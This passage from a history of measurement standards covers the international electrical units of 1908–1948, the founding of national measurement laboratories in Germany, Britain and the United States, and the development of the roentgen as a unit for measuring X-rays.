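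Choosing the second unit was harder. The Americans wanted the volt, because laboratories everywhere used standard cells and hardly anyone used the inconvenient silver voltameter. Supporters of the ampere replied that it was easier to measure absolutely, and many of them thought the voltameter was the simpler instrument. The conference chose the ampere, although NIST later judged that standard cells had been more certain than the voltameter at the time.

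Delegates from 22 countries met in London in October 1908 and confirmed the choice. They also gave the theoretical and legal units different names. The "ohm" was the absolute unit, and the "international ohm" was the resistance of the mercury column. They wrote the column's length as 106.300 centimetres, adding two zeros to show that the number was exact by definition. They defined the international volt as the voltage that drove one international ampere through one international ohm, so Ohm's law no longer needed a coefficient.

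Rayleigh presided over the London conference of 1908. Before the vote on the mercury definition of the ohm, he told the delegates that he wanted to "liberate" his conscience. He suspected that the mercury column was "a fifth wheel to the coach", since absolute measurements had become precise enough to define the ohm without it. The conference then adopted the definition.

Later measurements suggest that Rayleigh was a little early. By 1916 mercury columns in six countries agreed to about 2 parts in 100,000. The best absolute determination had an uncertainty of 4 parts in 100,000, so the column was still more reproducible, but only by a factor of about two. F. E. Smith of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had made that determination in 1913 with a version of Lorenz's spinning disc. He found the international ohm to be 1.00052 absolute ohms. The official figure in 1948 was 1.00049, within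 his stated margin.

### Seven weeks in Washington

The London delegates defined the ampere by the rate at which it deposits silver, but they did not agree on a procedure for depositing it because specialists' experiences with the voltameter differed too much. Most delegates voted for the rate anyway because they expected the choice of procedure to have little effect.

National laboratories tested their voltameters by using them to measure the voltage of a Weston cell. Before 1910 their results ranged from 1.01834 to 1.01879 volts, a spread of more than 0.04 per cent. To find out why, one British, one French and one German physicist took their coils, cells, voltameters and chemicals to the Bureau of Standards in Washington, where they worked with two American colleagues from 4 April to 25 May 1910. Four American engineering societies paid the visitors' expenses. At the second meeting the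 British delegate proposed that the report refer to laboratories, samples and methods rather than individuals, and the others agreed.

Resistance caused little trouble. The British and German ohms differed by only 10 parts per million, according to the International Technical Committee's *Report to the International Committee on Electrical Units and Standards* (1912). Only the British and German laboratories had built their own mercury standards. The American ohm was close to both, but the Americans had set their coils by comparison with British and German ones, so its agreement was not independent evidence. The French ohm differed by about 110 parts per million from the value the committee adopted. It was derived from "legal ohms" made in 1884 and kept at the Post and Telegraph office in Paris.

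Silver was harder. The physicists connected the different voltameters in series, so that the same current passed through all of them, and ran half an ampere for two hours. That should deposit

0.5 × 7,200 seconds × 0.001118 grams = 4.025 grams.

Voltameters with filter paper around the silver electrode gave deposits about 150 parts per million too heavy, or 0.6 milligrams on a 4-gram deposit. Experimenters used the paper to stop loose particles of silver from falling into the bowl. Work at the Bureau of Standards showed that the paper also changed the solution chemically, which increased the deposit. Most countries' official instructions required filter paper, so laboratories that followed them introduced this error.

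The committee excluded the filter-paper results and set the Weston cell at 1.0183 volts. The French and German delegates opposed writing a final specification for the voltameter until their laboratories had done more experiments. Later work identified several more sources of error, but no international body ever adopted a specification. The international ampere never had a complete definition, and laboratories maintained the unit with standard cells and coils.

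The committee's value took effect on 1 January 1911, and the main national laboratories began using the same volt. In the United States the volt grew by 0.08 per cent and the watt by 0.16 per cent, so a lamp that had needed 110 volts now needed 109.91. The Bureau of Standards planned to ask Congress for a new law but did not wait for one. It reasoned that the Act of 1894 defined the volt by Ohm's law and gave the Clark cell only as an approximation, which the Bureau could ignore. It also saw no likelihood that the international volt would need to change again.

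### The change of 1948

The shared units did not stay equal across countries. By 1931 the German volt had drifted by 82 parts per million, and in 1935 the French laboratory had to correct its ohm by about 70 parts per million and its volt by 76. Meanwhile, the reasons for defining units by recipe were disappearing. A laboratory in San Francisco could send a coil to Washington for testing much more cheaply than it could set up a mercury column. Chemists discovered that silver has two isotopes, forms with different atomic masses, so a deposit slightly richer in the lighter one would weigh less for the same current. Scientists who compared electrical energy with heat already had to correct for the gap between the international and the absolute units.

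In 1928 American engineers and a committee at Britain's National Physical Laboratory called for a return to absolute units. The German laboratory accepted the theory but feared the inconvenience. It proposed defining the units absolutely and then multiplying by fixed ratios, so that their sizes would not change. An international advisory committee decided in 1929 to adopt the absolute units themselves. The change was due in 1935 and then in 1940, but absolute measurements took longer than expected and war broke out. It finally came on 1 January 1948, with these official ratios:

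- 1 international ohm = 1.00049 absolute ohms
- 1 international volt = 1.00034 absolute volts

The mercury column's resistance had therefore been about 0.05 per cent too large. Rayleigh's fifth wheel had lasted 37 years. In American units, the watt changed by 0.0165 per cent, so the recorded consumption of a household that used 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have risen by half a kilowatt-hour. *Electrical and photometric units changed* (1947), a notice in an engineering journal, said the change would appreciably affect only high-precision measurements.

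The United States made this change too, under the Act of 1894. Congress had named both the absolute units and their practical representations without making either superior, so Silsbee considered the new units just as legal as the old ones. The looser wording had let the Bureau of Standards correct the volt twice without new legislation, but it would have given a court little help in deciding whether the German wattmeter was accurate. Congress replaced the Act in 1950. Under the new law, the Secretary of Commerce establishes the values of the units in absolute measure, and the legal values are those of the national reference standards the department maintains.

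## Why governments founded national measurement laboratories around 1900

The London conference of 1908 left electrical standards to an interim committee of fifteen scientists. As far as Silsbee could tell, all the committee did was choose the physicists who met in Washington in 1910 and announce their results. Congresses and committees can agree on units and organise experiments, but manufacturers need their instruments checked all year round, and somebody has to notice when two countries' volts begin to differ.

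Maintaining a country's measurement standards requires a laboratory with its own staff and equipment. The laboratory compares the standards with those of foreign laboratories, corrects them when they drift, and calibrates other people's instruments against them. Germany founded such a laboratory in 1887, and Britain and the United States followed around 1900.

### Germany: fifteen years of petitions

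In 1872 four men asked the Prussian government for an institute to improve scientific instruments: the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, the schoolteacher Karl Schellbach and Werner Siemens, whose firm made electrical equipment. According to the institute's modern successor, PTB (2008), the Prussian Academy of Sciences disliked technical work and flatly rejected the plan. Foerster then turned to the army's surveyors, whose chief, Field Marshal Moltke, saw the military value of precise instruments. Moltke set up a committee, which backed the institute. The education ministry agreed in 1875, but for seven years the Prussian parliament put off paying for a building.

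When the group revived the plan in 1882, the electrical industry was growing quickly and needed reliable units. The supporters also wanted to end France's dominance in metrology. In their petition of June 1883, quoted in *Der Genius Loci* (Kind, 2014), they argued that private firms would not do the work because it was difficult and expensive and promised no immediate return. In 1884 Siemens appealed to the imperial government instead of the Prussian one, arguing that when nations compete, the first to enter a new field has a decisive advantage. He also offered half a million marks in land or money. When he signed over the land, he required the government to pay for building and running the institute.

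Some opposition came from people the founders hoped to help. In 1886 the Association of German Engineers complained that the institute would mainly serve Siemens's personal interests and that its technical division would study the wrong problems. A society of instrument makers wrote to Chancellor Bismarck with similar doubts. Parliament's finance committee approved 160,000 marks for the technical division and nothing for the physics division. Siemens, Foerster and the crown prince lobbied again, and in March 1887 a newly elected parliament voted 700,000 marks for both. According to PTB, the argument about foreign competition in advanced technology was especially helpful.

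The institute was called the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (PTR), and Helmholtz became its first president. The American physicist Henry Carhart spent several months there as a guest in 1899. His paper *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* (Carhart, 1900) gives a higher figure for the first grant, 868,251 marks over three years. He reports that the PTR had 87 employees and had cost about a million dollars to build and equip.

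### Britain: an observatory that already tested instruments

Britain had a partial substitute for a national measurement laboratory. Kew Observatory, near London, had tested meteorological and other instruments for a fee since the 1850s, and the Board of Trade had run a laboratory for electrical standards since 1890.

In 1895 Douglas Galton, president of the British Association, called for a national physical laboratory. A deputation that included Lord Rayleigh took the case to the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, who was Rayleigh's uncle by marriage, as MacTutor's *Teddington, Middlesex* notes. The government appointed a committee of enquiry chaired by Rayleigh, and in July 1898 it recommended a laboratory under the control of the Royal Society. The Treasury provided a grant, and Richard Glazebrook, who had helped confirm Rayleigh's value for the ohm, became director.

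The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) took over Kew on 1 January 1900. Its founders had planned to expand there, but they went to Bushy House in Teddington instead because the public opposed new buildings at Kew, according to Grace's Guide's *National Physical Laboratory*. In 1900 American officials put the combined yearly budget of the new laboratory, Kew and two older standards offices at the equivalent of $62,100, a little over half of what they thought Germany spent.

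### The United States: "national humiliation"

A conference of electrical experts in Philadelphia asked Congress for a bureau of standards in 1884. Sixteen years later, the federal Office of Weights and Measures had a yearly budget of $9,410 and still sent alternating-current instruments to Germany and England for checking.

NIST's *Measures for Progress*, a history of the American laboratory, collects the complaints that Congress heard in 1900. Henry Rowland testified that lighting companies had agreed to call a certain lamp 2,000 candlepower, although by British or German standards it gave 400 or 500. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard said that the electrical industry, with $200 million invested, faced frequent and costly lawsuits because it had no recognised standards. When American electrical engineers met to discuss Carhart's paper, the physicist Samuel Sheldon said he had tested similar products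 from two companies. Each company's products varied by little more than 0.1 per cent, but the two companies' products differed from each other by about 2 per cent because the companies relied on different standards.

The campaign for an American standards bureau came from inside the government. Lyman Gage, the Treasury secretary, brought in Samuel Stratton, a physics professor from Chicago, who drafted the bill and collected endorsements from scientific societies, manufacturers, railways and government departments. The bill provided for 21 staff and about $345,000, including $250,000 for a laboratory building. Several congressmen thought the salaries too high, and the Senate cut the staff to 13. Joseph Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said there should be no such bureau. The president of the electrical engineers' institute sent a telegram calling the lack of American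 standards a "national humiliation". Congress passed the bill on 3 March 1901 with about $317,000 in funding.

NIST notes that some Americans disliked the idea of the federal government imposing standards on industry. The new National Bureau of Standards had no power to impose any. It could test a company's instruments for a fee, but enforcement was up to the states.

### Industrial demand or national rivalry?

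The simplest explanation is that industry needed these laboratories, and customers did use them. According to Carhart, the PTR calibrated 18,777 thermometers, 183 direct-current instruments and 133 standard cells in a single year. But customers paid a subsidised price. The PTR charged about a quarter of what a calibration cost, and fees brought in only about 40,000 of the 334,000 marks it spent each year. This fits the petitioners' argument that the work would not be profitable for a private business.

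Industry was much less prominent in the founding campaigns. German engineers and instrument makers opposed the PTR. In America, Stratton gathered the endorsements himself and then directed the bureau for 21 years, so the long list of companies that endorsed it is weak evidence that they would have acted without him. At the meeting on Carhart's paper, one engineer warned that scientific societies would achieve little unless they got rich corporations to use their influence. Another passed on a congressman's advice that members write to their own representatives and that Washington officials stay in the background.

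National rivalry helped these campaigners by giving politicians a reason to act. The Germans pointed to France, Britain and Russia, and later the British and Americans pointed to Germany. The comparisons were sometimes generous to the PTR. NIST's history mentions Germany's world monopoly in aniline dyes when describing how well the PTR worked with industry, but Carhart's list of a year's work in the PTR's chemistry department covers salts, platinum and thermometer liquids, not dyes. The PTR more plausibly helped the makers of scientific instruments, since it tested their products and they openly credited it with their growth.

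*University physicists and the origins of the National Physical Laboratory, 1830–1900* argues that lobbying by academic physicists only partly explains why Britain founded the laboratory. Instrument testing was already Kew Observatory's main business before these physicists dominated its governing committee, so the laboratory partly continued an existing service.

Industrial need explains most of the laboratories' daily work, but it does not explain the timing well. American electrical experts had already asked for a bureau in 1884. The main differences by 1900 were that the proposal had a well-placed sponsor and an energetic organiser, and that other countries had laboratories Americans envied. Industrial need also explains the laboratories' testing better than their research, which politicians were more reluctant to fund. The German finance committee had tried to remove the physics division,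 and the engineers' president advised Americans to start with calibration and add research later.

Britain and the United States first adopted legal electrical units in 1894, before either had a national laboratory, whereas Germany founded its laboratory eleven years before passing its law. The American bureau depended on the PTR in Berlin for some time. It bought its resistance coils in Germany and had the PTR certify them, so it initially used the German ohm.

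### How a laboratory keeps a unit

Once the national laboratories offered calibration, hardly anyone else needed to build the standards specified in law, such as the mercury column. Users relied on the laboratories' coils instead.

The laboratory also needs a way to tell whether its own coils have changed. The American bureau kept a group of its best coils and assumed that their average resistance stayed constant between comparisons. The table shows how this works with four imaginary one-ohm coils, with figures in parts per million above or below one ohm.

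| Coil | Value last year | Value now, if the average of all four is unchanged | Value now, without coil D in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| B | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| D | −2 | +7 | +10 |

The laboratory can measure only the differences between coils. If it assumes the average is still zero, coils A, B and C all seem to have fallen by 3 parts per million while D has risen by 9. It is much more likely that only D has changed, rising by 12. The laboratory replaces D with a spare and uses the other three to maintain the unit.

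A slow drift is harder to spot because it may look harmless in any single year. When the bureau found that a standard cell had been losing voltage for years, it recalculated every value from the start of the decline, leaving that cell out. Silsbee calls this "recapturing" the unit. It makes the official volt jump, as it did by 4.6 parts per million in September 1933, but it stops small errors from accumulating.

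If the resistance of all four coils rose by 12 parts per million, the laboratory would not detect the change by comparing them, because the differences between them would stay the same. Silsbee admits that the American ohm was steady from 1909 to 1932 partly through luck, because some of its ten coils rose in resistance while others fell. The British and German laboratories each relied on four coils, which tended to rise. They discovered this by checking the coils against mercury columns, and reduced their ohms by 30 and 33 parts per million. The laboratories that maintained the ohm therefore still needed the mercury columns as a check, even though ordinary users did not.

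### The German volt in 1931

A laboratory can also check its standards by comparing them with another country's, since two laboratories' coils or cells are unlikely to drift by the same amount. For years after 1910, laboratories made these comparisons only occasionally. When an American scientist was crossing the Atlantic on other business, the bureau often persuaded him to take some coils and cells along. The journey could disturb them, so the home laboratory measured them before they left and again when they returned.

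By 1931 the German volt was moving away from the British and American ones. The PTR invited the British and American laboratories to help re-establish the German unit. P. Vigoureux of the NPL and G. W. Vinal of the American bureau took cells and coils to Berlin, where the group compared them with the German standards. They also measured currents with several types of silver voltameter, the instrument that had caused so much trouble in Washington. The PTR then increased its volt by 82 parts per million.

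In a 100-volt circuit, that is an error of about 8 thousandths of a volt, which is far too small to matter to a household and about a twelfth of the largest gap between the British and German volts before 1911. But the oldest of the three laboratories had let its unit drift by this much, and Silsbee could not tell when most of the drift had occurred. The same experiments indicated that the American volt had changed by less than 10 parts per million since 1912.

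Two independent checks could agree on a wrong answer. After the Second World War, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris compared its coils with American ones. It believed the resistance of its own coils had been rising steadily, which implied that the American ohm had grown by 7.5 parts per million since 1939. A separate comparison showed that the British and American ohms had moved apart by 16 parts per million, and splitting the difference implied an American increase of 8. The two figures nearly matched, but the American coils were so good that such a change seemed improbable. The NPL rechecked its coils, found that several had diverged, and raised its provisional value for the British ohm by 18.2 parts per million. The accepted American increase fell to 0.9 parts per million. Silsbee thought the episode showed why laboratories needed absolute measurements, which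 do not depend on any coil staying the same.

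## Measuring X-rays before and after the roentgen of 1928

Ionizing radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, leaving the atoms electrically charged. X-rays do this, and so do the gamma rays and fast particles that radium gives off.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors soon began treating patients with them. Too little radiation did nothing for a tumour and too much burned the skin, but doctors had no unit for the amount. They relied on *provisional measures*, which people use in practice before they agree on a unit. The telegraph companies had done the same when they measured resistance in lengths of wire.

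### Salts, pastilles and photographic strips

In 1902 Guido Holzknecht, a radiologist in Vienna, introduced a fused mixture of potassium chloride and sodium carbonate that changed colour under X-rays. A doctor exposed a sample during the treatment and matched its colour against a scale. In 1904 two French doctors, Raymond Sabouraud and Henri Noiré, introduced the pastille, a small capsule of barium platinocyanide that also changed colour. In 1905 Robert Kienböck introduced a method that used strips of silver bromide photographic paper. The doctor developed the strip after the treatment and judged the dose by how dark it was. *Time-Line of the Evolution to the End of the 20th Century* (Mould, 2016) lists more than half a dozen units of dose from 1902 to 1908.

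Matching shades by eye is imprecise, but a worse fault of these methods was that two treatments could turn a pastille the same shade and affect the patient differently. This was possible because X-rays differ in wavelength. "Hard" rays, with short wavelengths, pass deep into the body, while "soft" ones mostly stop near the surface. Barium, platinum and silver atoms are much heavier than most atoms in skin, so a change from soft to hard rays affects a pastille or strip differently from the skin.

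Doctors could convert one X-ray measure into another only by trying both on the same beam, and the conversion might fail for a more or less penetrating beam. The physicist Lauriston Taylor, who ran the American government's X-ray laboratory from 1927, recalls in the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981) that these methods were related only empirically. In 1925 Britain's National Physical Laboratory was still calibrating with pastilles.

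The pastille and the strip did not provide a check on doctors' judgement of the skin either. Their makers had calibrated both by skin reactions, according to Gleßmer-Junike's history of early X-ray measurement, *X-Strahlen, Radiometer und Hauteinheitsdosis* (2015).

### The erythema dose

Many doctors measured X-rays by the *erythema dose*, the amount of radiation that reddened the skin. This required no instrument and was directly related to the injury doctors wanted to avoid. But the redness took days to appear, which was too late to correct a mistake. In 1924 a hospital in South Carolina reported that it had discovered from its patients' skin that the output of its X-ray tubes was varying by as much as 40 per cent.

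Doctors also disagreed about what an erythema dose was. In *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*, the American radiologist Portmann quoted two definitions. One was the dose that caused faint reddening or bronzing within ten to twenty days in 80 per cent of cases. The other was the dose that made hair fall out in three weeks, or produced pronounced reddening in a young blonde within about five to seven days. The second definition was also internally inconsistent, because hard rays remove hair at about half the intensity that reddens skin.

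Portmann added that the reaction depended on the patient's age and complexion, the part of the body, and how well the observer saw colours. The unit also could not be divided, because half an erythema dose produces no visible redness. He thought measuring radiation this way made about as much sense as judging a flame's heat by how brown it turned a steak.

In 1922 the German physicist Albert Bachem compared the "skin dose" given at five clinics. The two in Frankfurt gave about 20 and 30 per cent less radiation than the one in Bonn, and those in Düsseldorf and Berlin gave about 25 per cent more. The largest dose was about 1.8 times the smallest.

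Leonhard Grebe and Heinrich Martius did a larger survey in 1924 of 27 X-ray machines at 14 institutions. They used the same kind of electrical measurement everywhere and stated the results in R, a new German unit. The erythema dose ranged from about 300 to 1,100 R, with a mean of 580. Grebe and Martius stressed that the doses varied because doctors had different ideas of a normal erythema, not because patients differed.

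Other studies, in Freiburg and the United States, extended the range to between 170 and 1,800 R. Some of that disagreement came from the measurements. Grebe said that the Freiburg calculation contained an error, and that he and Martius had left out radiation scattered back from the body, which added about 80 per cent to the dose. Multiplying their figures by 1.8 gives a range of roughly 540 to 1,980 R, which includes the American results. But the correction raises all their figures by the same factor, so the largest dose in their survey is still 3.7 times the smallest, whereas Rowland had found a disagreement of 4 per cent over the ohm very strange.

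### Measuring the charge in air

X-rays knock electrons out of atoms in the air, and the freed electrons and charged atoms let the air conduct electricity. In 1908 the French physicist Paul Villard proposed using this effect to measure X-rays. His unit was the amount that frees one electrostatic unit of charge in each cubic centimetre of air at normal temperature and pressure. An electrostatic unit is about a third of a billionth of a coulomb, or the charge of about two billion electrons.

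Villard's unit, like Weber's unit of resistance, did not depend on any particular object. The atoms in air are also about as light as those in soft tissue, so air's response to hard and soft rays is much closer to tissue's than a pastille's is. Even so, Villard marked the scale of his own instrument in Holzknecht's units, and hardly any laboratory adopted his proposal before 1920.

An electron knocked loose by X-rays can travel several centimetres through air, freeing more charge as it goes. In a small chamber it hits the wall first, so the measurement misses the charge it would have freed. In 1906 the German physicist Julius Herweg used a magnet to curl the electrons' paths inside a chamber, and in some conditions the ionization more than doubled. X-rays also knock electrons out of the chamber's walls, which adds charge that does not come from X-rays hitting the air. Two laboratories could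 therefore follow Villard's definition exactly and still get different results because their chambers were different.

Hermann Behnken of the PTR, the German national laboratory, published a definition of an X-ray unit in 1923 and 1924. It counted all the ionization that the electrons could produce in air and excluded any effect of the chamber walls. The German Roentgen Society adopted the unit in April 1924 and called it the Röntgen, or R.

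Behnken's first standard instrument contained air at up to about six atmospheres, so that electrons would stop within a small space. He later realised that in such dense air many of the charges recombined before the instrument could collect them, which made its readings up to 15 per cent too low. William Duane's standard at Harvard read 10 to 15 per cent too low because it was poorly designed.

France had its own Röntgen, also with the symbol R. Iser Solomon, a radiologist at the Hôpital Saint-Antoine in Paris, defined it as the amount of X-rays that produces the same ionization as one gram of radium does in one second. The radium had to be two centimetres from the measuring chamber, behind half a millimetre of platinum. A gram of radium had cost some $70,000 in the 1910s, so Solomon calibrated his chamber with about 20 milligrams and calculated the effect of a full gram from that.

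Radium was a practical choice. Two physicists in Frankfurt, Bruno Winawer and S. Sachs, had suggested a similar unit in 1915, pointing out that a radium sample hardly changes and that most clinics already had one. Solomon learned of their proposal only after publishing his own. According to Behnken, German researchers hardly knew of Solomon's unit because they were cut off from French publications.

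One German R equalled 2.25 French R, although the ratio changed with the wavelength of the rays. At that ratio, a German dose of 600 R was about 1,350 French R. A German doctor who read "1,350 R" in a French article and took it for the German unit would have given more than twice the intended dose.

### The London congress of 1925

The First International Congress of Radiology met in London in July 1925 and devoted a session to units. The British physicist William Bragg opened it by saying that physicists should choose the unit, X-ray specialists should design the standard apparatus, and hospitals should work out how the measurements related to treatment results.

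The speakers who followed often mixed these tasks together. Antoine Béclère, whom Solomon assisted, said that doctors needed enough precision to reproduce a treatment, and that physicists would never be able to tell them how much energy each living cell absorbed. Otto Glasser, a physicist from Cleveland, and Sidney Russ from London supported ionization chambers. Lucien Mallet from Paris proposed yet another unit based on radium. The chairman, C. E. S. Phillips, had to remind the meeting that it had already voted unanimously for an international committee.

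The congress could not choose a unit. Germany and France used the same name for two different units, so choosing either would have meant overruling a national group. Doctors and physicists also disagreed about what the measurement was for. National societies had to nominate the committee's members, and Phillips thought it impractical to name them immediately. The congress asked six British physicists to write to the societies. Gleßmer-Junike points out that the British had the advantage of not being involved in the rivalry between the German and French units.

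The committee eventually became the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU). The ICRU traces its origins to London but dates its official beginning to the next congress, at Stockholm in 1928. *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)* (Taylor, 1958) puts its formation in 1925 and attributes it mainly to the lack of an internationally accepted unit.

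### The definition of 1928

At Stockholm the committee adopted the roentgen, with a small "r" as its symbol. The wording was almost the same as in the German definition of 1924. One roentgen was the amount of X-radiation that produced a certain charge in air under these conditions:

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "the secondary electrons are fully utilized" | The electrons that X-rays knock out of the air must use up their energy in air, so that the measurement includes all the charge they free |
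| "the wall effect of the chamber is avoided" | Electrons from the chamber's walls must not add to the charge |
| "one cubic centimeter of atmospheric air at 0°C and 76 cm mercury pressure" | This fixes the amount of air, because a cubic centimetre of warmer or thinner air contains fewer atoms |
| "one electrostatic unit of charge" | This fixes the amount of charge |
| "at saturation current" | The voltage must be high enough to collect the charges before they recombine, so that raising it further makes no difference |

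The German definition had specified air at 18 °C, whereas the 1928 definition specified 0 °C. Colder air is denser, so a cubic centimetre of it yields more charge from the same rays. This made the new unit about 6 per cent smaller, and a dose of 600 German R became about 640 r.

The committee did not prescribe an instrument. Portmann thought this was wise, because experienced physicists already knew which details mattered, but he admitted that many clinicians were unsure how accurate the roentgen was. He expected the next congress to choose a preferred design.

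National laboratories settled on the *free-air chamber*. A narrow beam of X-rays enters a shielded box through a hole of known area and passes between two metal plates without touching either. The plates are far enough apart that the electrons the X-rays knock out of the air run out of energy before reaching them. A high voltage between the plates pulls the charges out of the air, and the experimenter measures the charge that reaches a collecting plate of known length. Guard plates on each side keep the electric field straight, so the collector draws charge only from the space directly opposite it.

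Some electrons that start opposite the collector travel past its ends, but about as many arrive from neighbouring parts of the beam. The total charge therefore matches what the electrons from a known volume of air would produce. That volume is the area of the hole multiplied by the length of the collector.

Suppose the hole is 8 millimetres across and the collector is 10 centimetres long. The area of the hole is 0.503 square centimetres, so the volume is 5.03 cubic centimetres. If the collector receives 200 electrostatic units in a minute, that is

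200 / 5.03 = 39.8 units per cubic centimetre.

At 20 °C and normal pressure the air is thinner than the definition requires, so the experimenter multiplies by 293/273, the ratio of the two absolute temperatures, and gets 42.7 roentgens per minute. An error of 1 per cent in the diameter of the hole would change this result by 2 per cent.

### Comparing the national standards

The American Bureau of Standards started its X-ray programme because its users demanded one. Stratton had to collect endorsements from industry in the campaign to create the Bureau, but doctors lobbied for the X-ray programme themselves. A radiologist from San Francisco told his colleagues that Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, would welcome as many letters as they cared to send. The Bureau eventually got $30,000 a year for the work.

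Dimitrokali and Rentetzi (2025) describe in *Lauriston Taylor* how Taylor joined the Bureau in 1927, aged 25, expecting to study X-ray spectra. The man he had come to work with left within a week, leaving Taylor in charge of measuring doses. He inherited a chamber of Duane's type, a brass box eight inches square, which was supposed to become the national standard. His first experiments showed that its plates were too close together and too near the grounded casing. He estimated the resulting uncertainty at 25 per cent.

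Behnken visited the United States that autumn with a small chamber to compare standards with Duane, Glasser and the Bureau, though Taylor's 1958 history dates the comparison to 1928. The Bureau had nothing suitable to compare. Gleßmer-Junike reports that the remaining differences between the German and American results disappeared after Behnken made repairs to the American apparatus, but there is no record of what he repaired. Behnken's chamber was not itself a standard, and like travelling coils and cells it could change on the journey.

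Taylor wanted to carry the standard itself, but a free-air chamber was too bulky. He found a solution in the Bureau's electrical division, where Silsbee and two colleagues were building an instrument to measure high voltages. They kept its electric field uniform by surrounding it with metal rings at graded voltages. Taylor used fine wires in the same way around the open sides of his chamber, which let him shrink most of its dimensions by a factor of three or four. The equipment still weighed about 140 kilograms with its accessories.

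In 1931 he took it to London, Berlin and Paris. At the NPL, his chamber and the British one agreed closely in the first few trials, partly by luck. The next day he and his British colleague Walter Binks compared the parts of the two systems separately and found that the parts did not match. The largest difference was in the area of the hole. The British had drilled theirs in lead, while the American hole had a smooth, slightly tapered edge that was easier to measure. After they corrected this and several smaller errors, the two standards agreed to about 1 per cent.

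In Berlin, Behnken had replaced his pressure chamber with a large cylinder of air at ordinary pressure. Its readings agreed with those from Taylor's chamber to a little over half a per cent, at up to 180,000 volts. France had no national laboratory for this work, so in Paris Taylor used a hospital treatment machine. He could measure only the ratio between Solomon's unit and the roentgen, which was about 2.2. Solomon then accepted the free-air chamber as his fundamental standard, and the Bureau made him a copy of Taylor's chamber.

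An agreement of 1 per cent was much closer than doctors needed, given that their erythema doses had differed nearly fourfold. By 1931 these laboratories had settled the measurement of X-rays in ordinary medical use. A hospital benefited only if it had its own instrument calibrated against one of their standards. The laboratories had also missed a small error. In the 1950s the Bureau found that Taylor's travelling chamber was accurate up to about 160,000 volts but read some 2 per cent too low at 200,000, the highest voltage he had designed it for.

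### A committee of forty and the definition of 1937

The international committee allowed two members from each country at the congress, usually a physicist and a radiologist. About fifty countries took part, so it could have had a hundred members, but only 40 people attended in 1928, 39 in 1931, 33 in 1934 and 41 in 1937. Taylor recalls that eight or ten of them did the work, while many others felt that their countries should have a say, which led to "an enormous amount of useless discussion". The honorary chairmen often knew little about radiology, nobody kept formal minutes, and the whole committee met only every three years.

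This is the view of an insider, the committee's longtime secretary and later its chairman, but the committee's history supports it. In 1934 the American, French, German, Italian and Swedish representatives agreed in advance on a new wording for the roentgen. According to the account published by the National Bureau of Standards, the British physicist E. A. Owen presented the proposals to a subcommittee and then attacked them. The others withdrew the new wording, and the rest of the report passed "through sheer exhaustion". The same meeting created an executive subcommittee of six to prepare technical decisions. When the committee reorganised in 1950, it limited itself to thirteen members, chosen for technical ability rather than nationality.

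By the mid-1930s the 1928 definition of the roentgen was causing difficulties because physicists were producing X-rays at up to a million volts. The electrons these X-rays release travel so far that much of the ionization happens outside the beam. Taylor pointed out in a 1936 note that the charge freed inside a particular cubic centimetre then depends on the width of the beam, and may be many times greater in a wide beam than in a narrow one. A free-air chamber instead measures all the charge produced by electrons from a known volume, wherever they produce it. The 1928 definition did not clearly distinguish these two quantities.

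The committee reworded the definition at Chicago in 1937. The roentgen became the amount of X-rays or gamma rays for which the electrons released from 0.001293 grams of air produce, in air, ions carrying one electrostatic unit of charge of either sign. That is the mass of one cubic centimetre of air under the conditions specified in 1928, so the size of the unit stayed the same. Under the new definition, the electrons must come from that mass of air but can produce their ions anywhere in air. The definition also no longer mentions the chamber walls or the saturation current. Taylor described the earlier version as "more a definition of a device than a physical quantity", since its conditions made sense only to someone operating a chamber.

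Laboratories still had to build a chamber, even with a definition that did not refer to one. Taylor's group calculated that a free-air chamber for million-volt X-rays would have to be a cube about twelve feet on each side, so they tried compressed air instead.

The committee also called the roentgen a unit of "quantity or dose", which caused confusion for years. The roentgen measures what physicists now call *exposure*, the ionization that X-rays or gamma rays produce in air. It does not directly measure the energy a patient's body absorbs, and the ICRU had no unit for that until it adopted the rad in 1953.

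## From ionization in air to dose in the body: changing the quantity itself

By 1931 the national laboratories' measurements of the ionization that X-rays produce in air agreed to within about 1 per cent. But treatment depended on a related but different quantity, the energy that the body absorbs. A radiologist treating a tumour near the jaw, for example, wants to know how much energy the tumour and the bone beside it each absorb.

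ICRU's *Radiation Quantities and Units* (1962) explains that air was a sensible stand-in for soft tissue in 1928 because equal exposures had roughly equal effects on patients at the energies then available. Nuclear reactors and particle accelerators later exposed people to neutrons, beta rays (fast electrons) and alpha particles (helium nuclei). The roentgen covered only X-rays and gamma rays, so a worker exposed to both gamma rays and neutrons could not add the two in roentgens.

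The unit was also hard to realise at high energies. A free-air chamber relies on electrons entering the measured air to make up for those leaving it. Very energetic X-rays release electrons that travel for metres, and the beam weakens noticeably over such distances, so gains and losses no longer balance. ICRU (1957) put the practical limit of the roentgen at 3 million electronvolts, and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.)

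### From charge to energy

Converting a reading in roentgens into absorbed energy takes two steps for air. One roentgen frees one electrostatic unit of charge, or 3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs, for every 0.001293 grams of air:

3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs / 1.293 × 10⁻⁶ kilograms = 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulombs per kilogram.

Producing one pair of ions in air uses about 34 electronvolts on average, which is the same as 34 joules per coulomb of charge. So one roentgen deposits

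2.58 × 10⁻⁴ × 34 = 0.0088 joules per kilogram.

A joule per kilogram of absorbed energy is now called a *gray*, so this is 0.0088 grays. In 1956 the ICRU thought that the true energy per ion pair probably lay between 33 and 35 electronvolts. This uncertainty, about 3 per cent either way, was larger than the disagreement between the national standards for measuring the charge.

For any other material, the physicist also has to know how much energy a gram of it absorbs compared with a gram of air in the same beam. Soft tissue absorbs slightly more than air, so one roentgen gives it a little under 0.01 grays. Bone absorbs more than soft tissue at low X-ray energies because it contains calcium and phosphorus, whose atoms have more protons than most of those in muscle. At these energies, an atom often absorbs an X-ray photon completely and ejects an electron, and the chance of this rises steeply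 with the number of protons.

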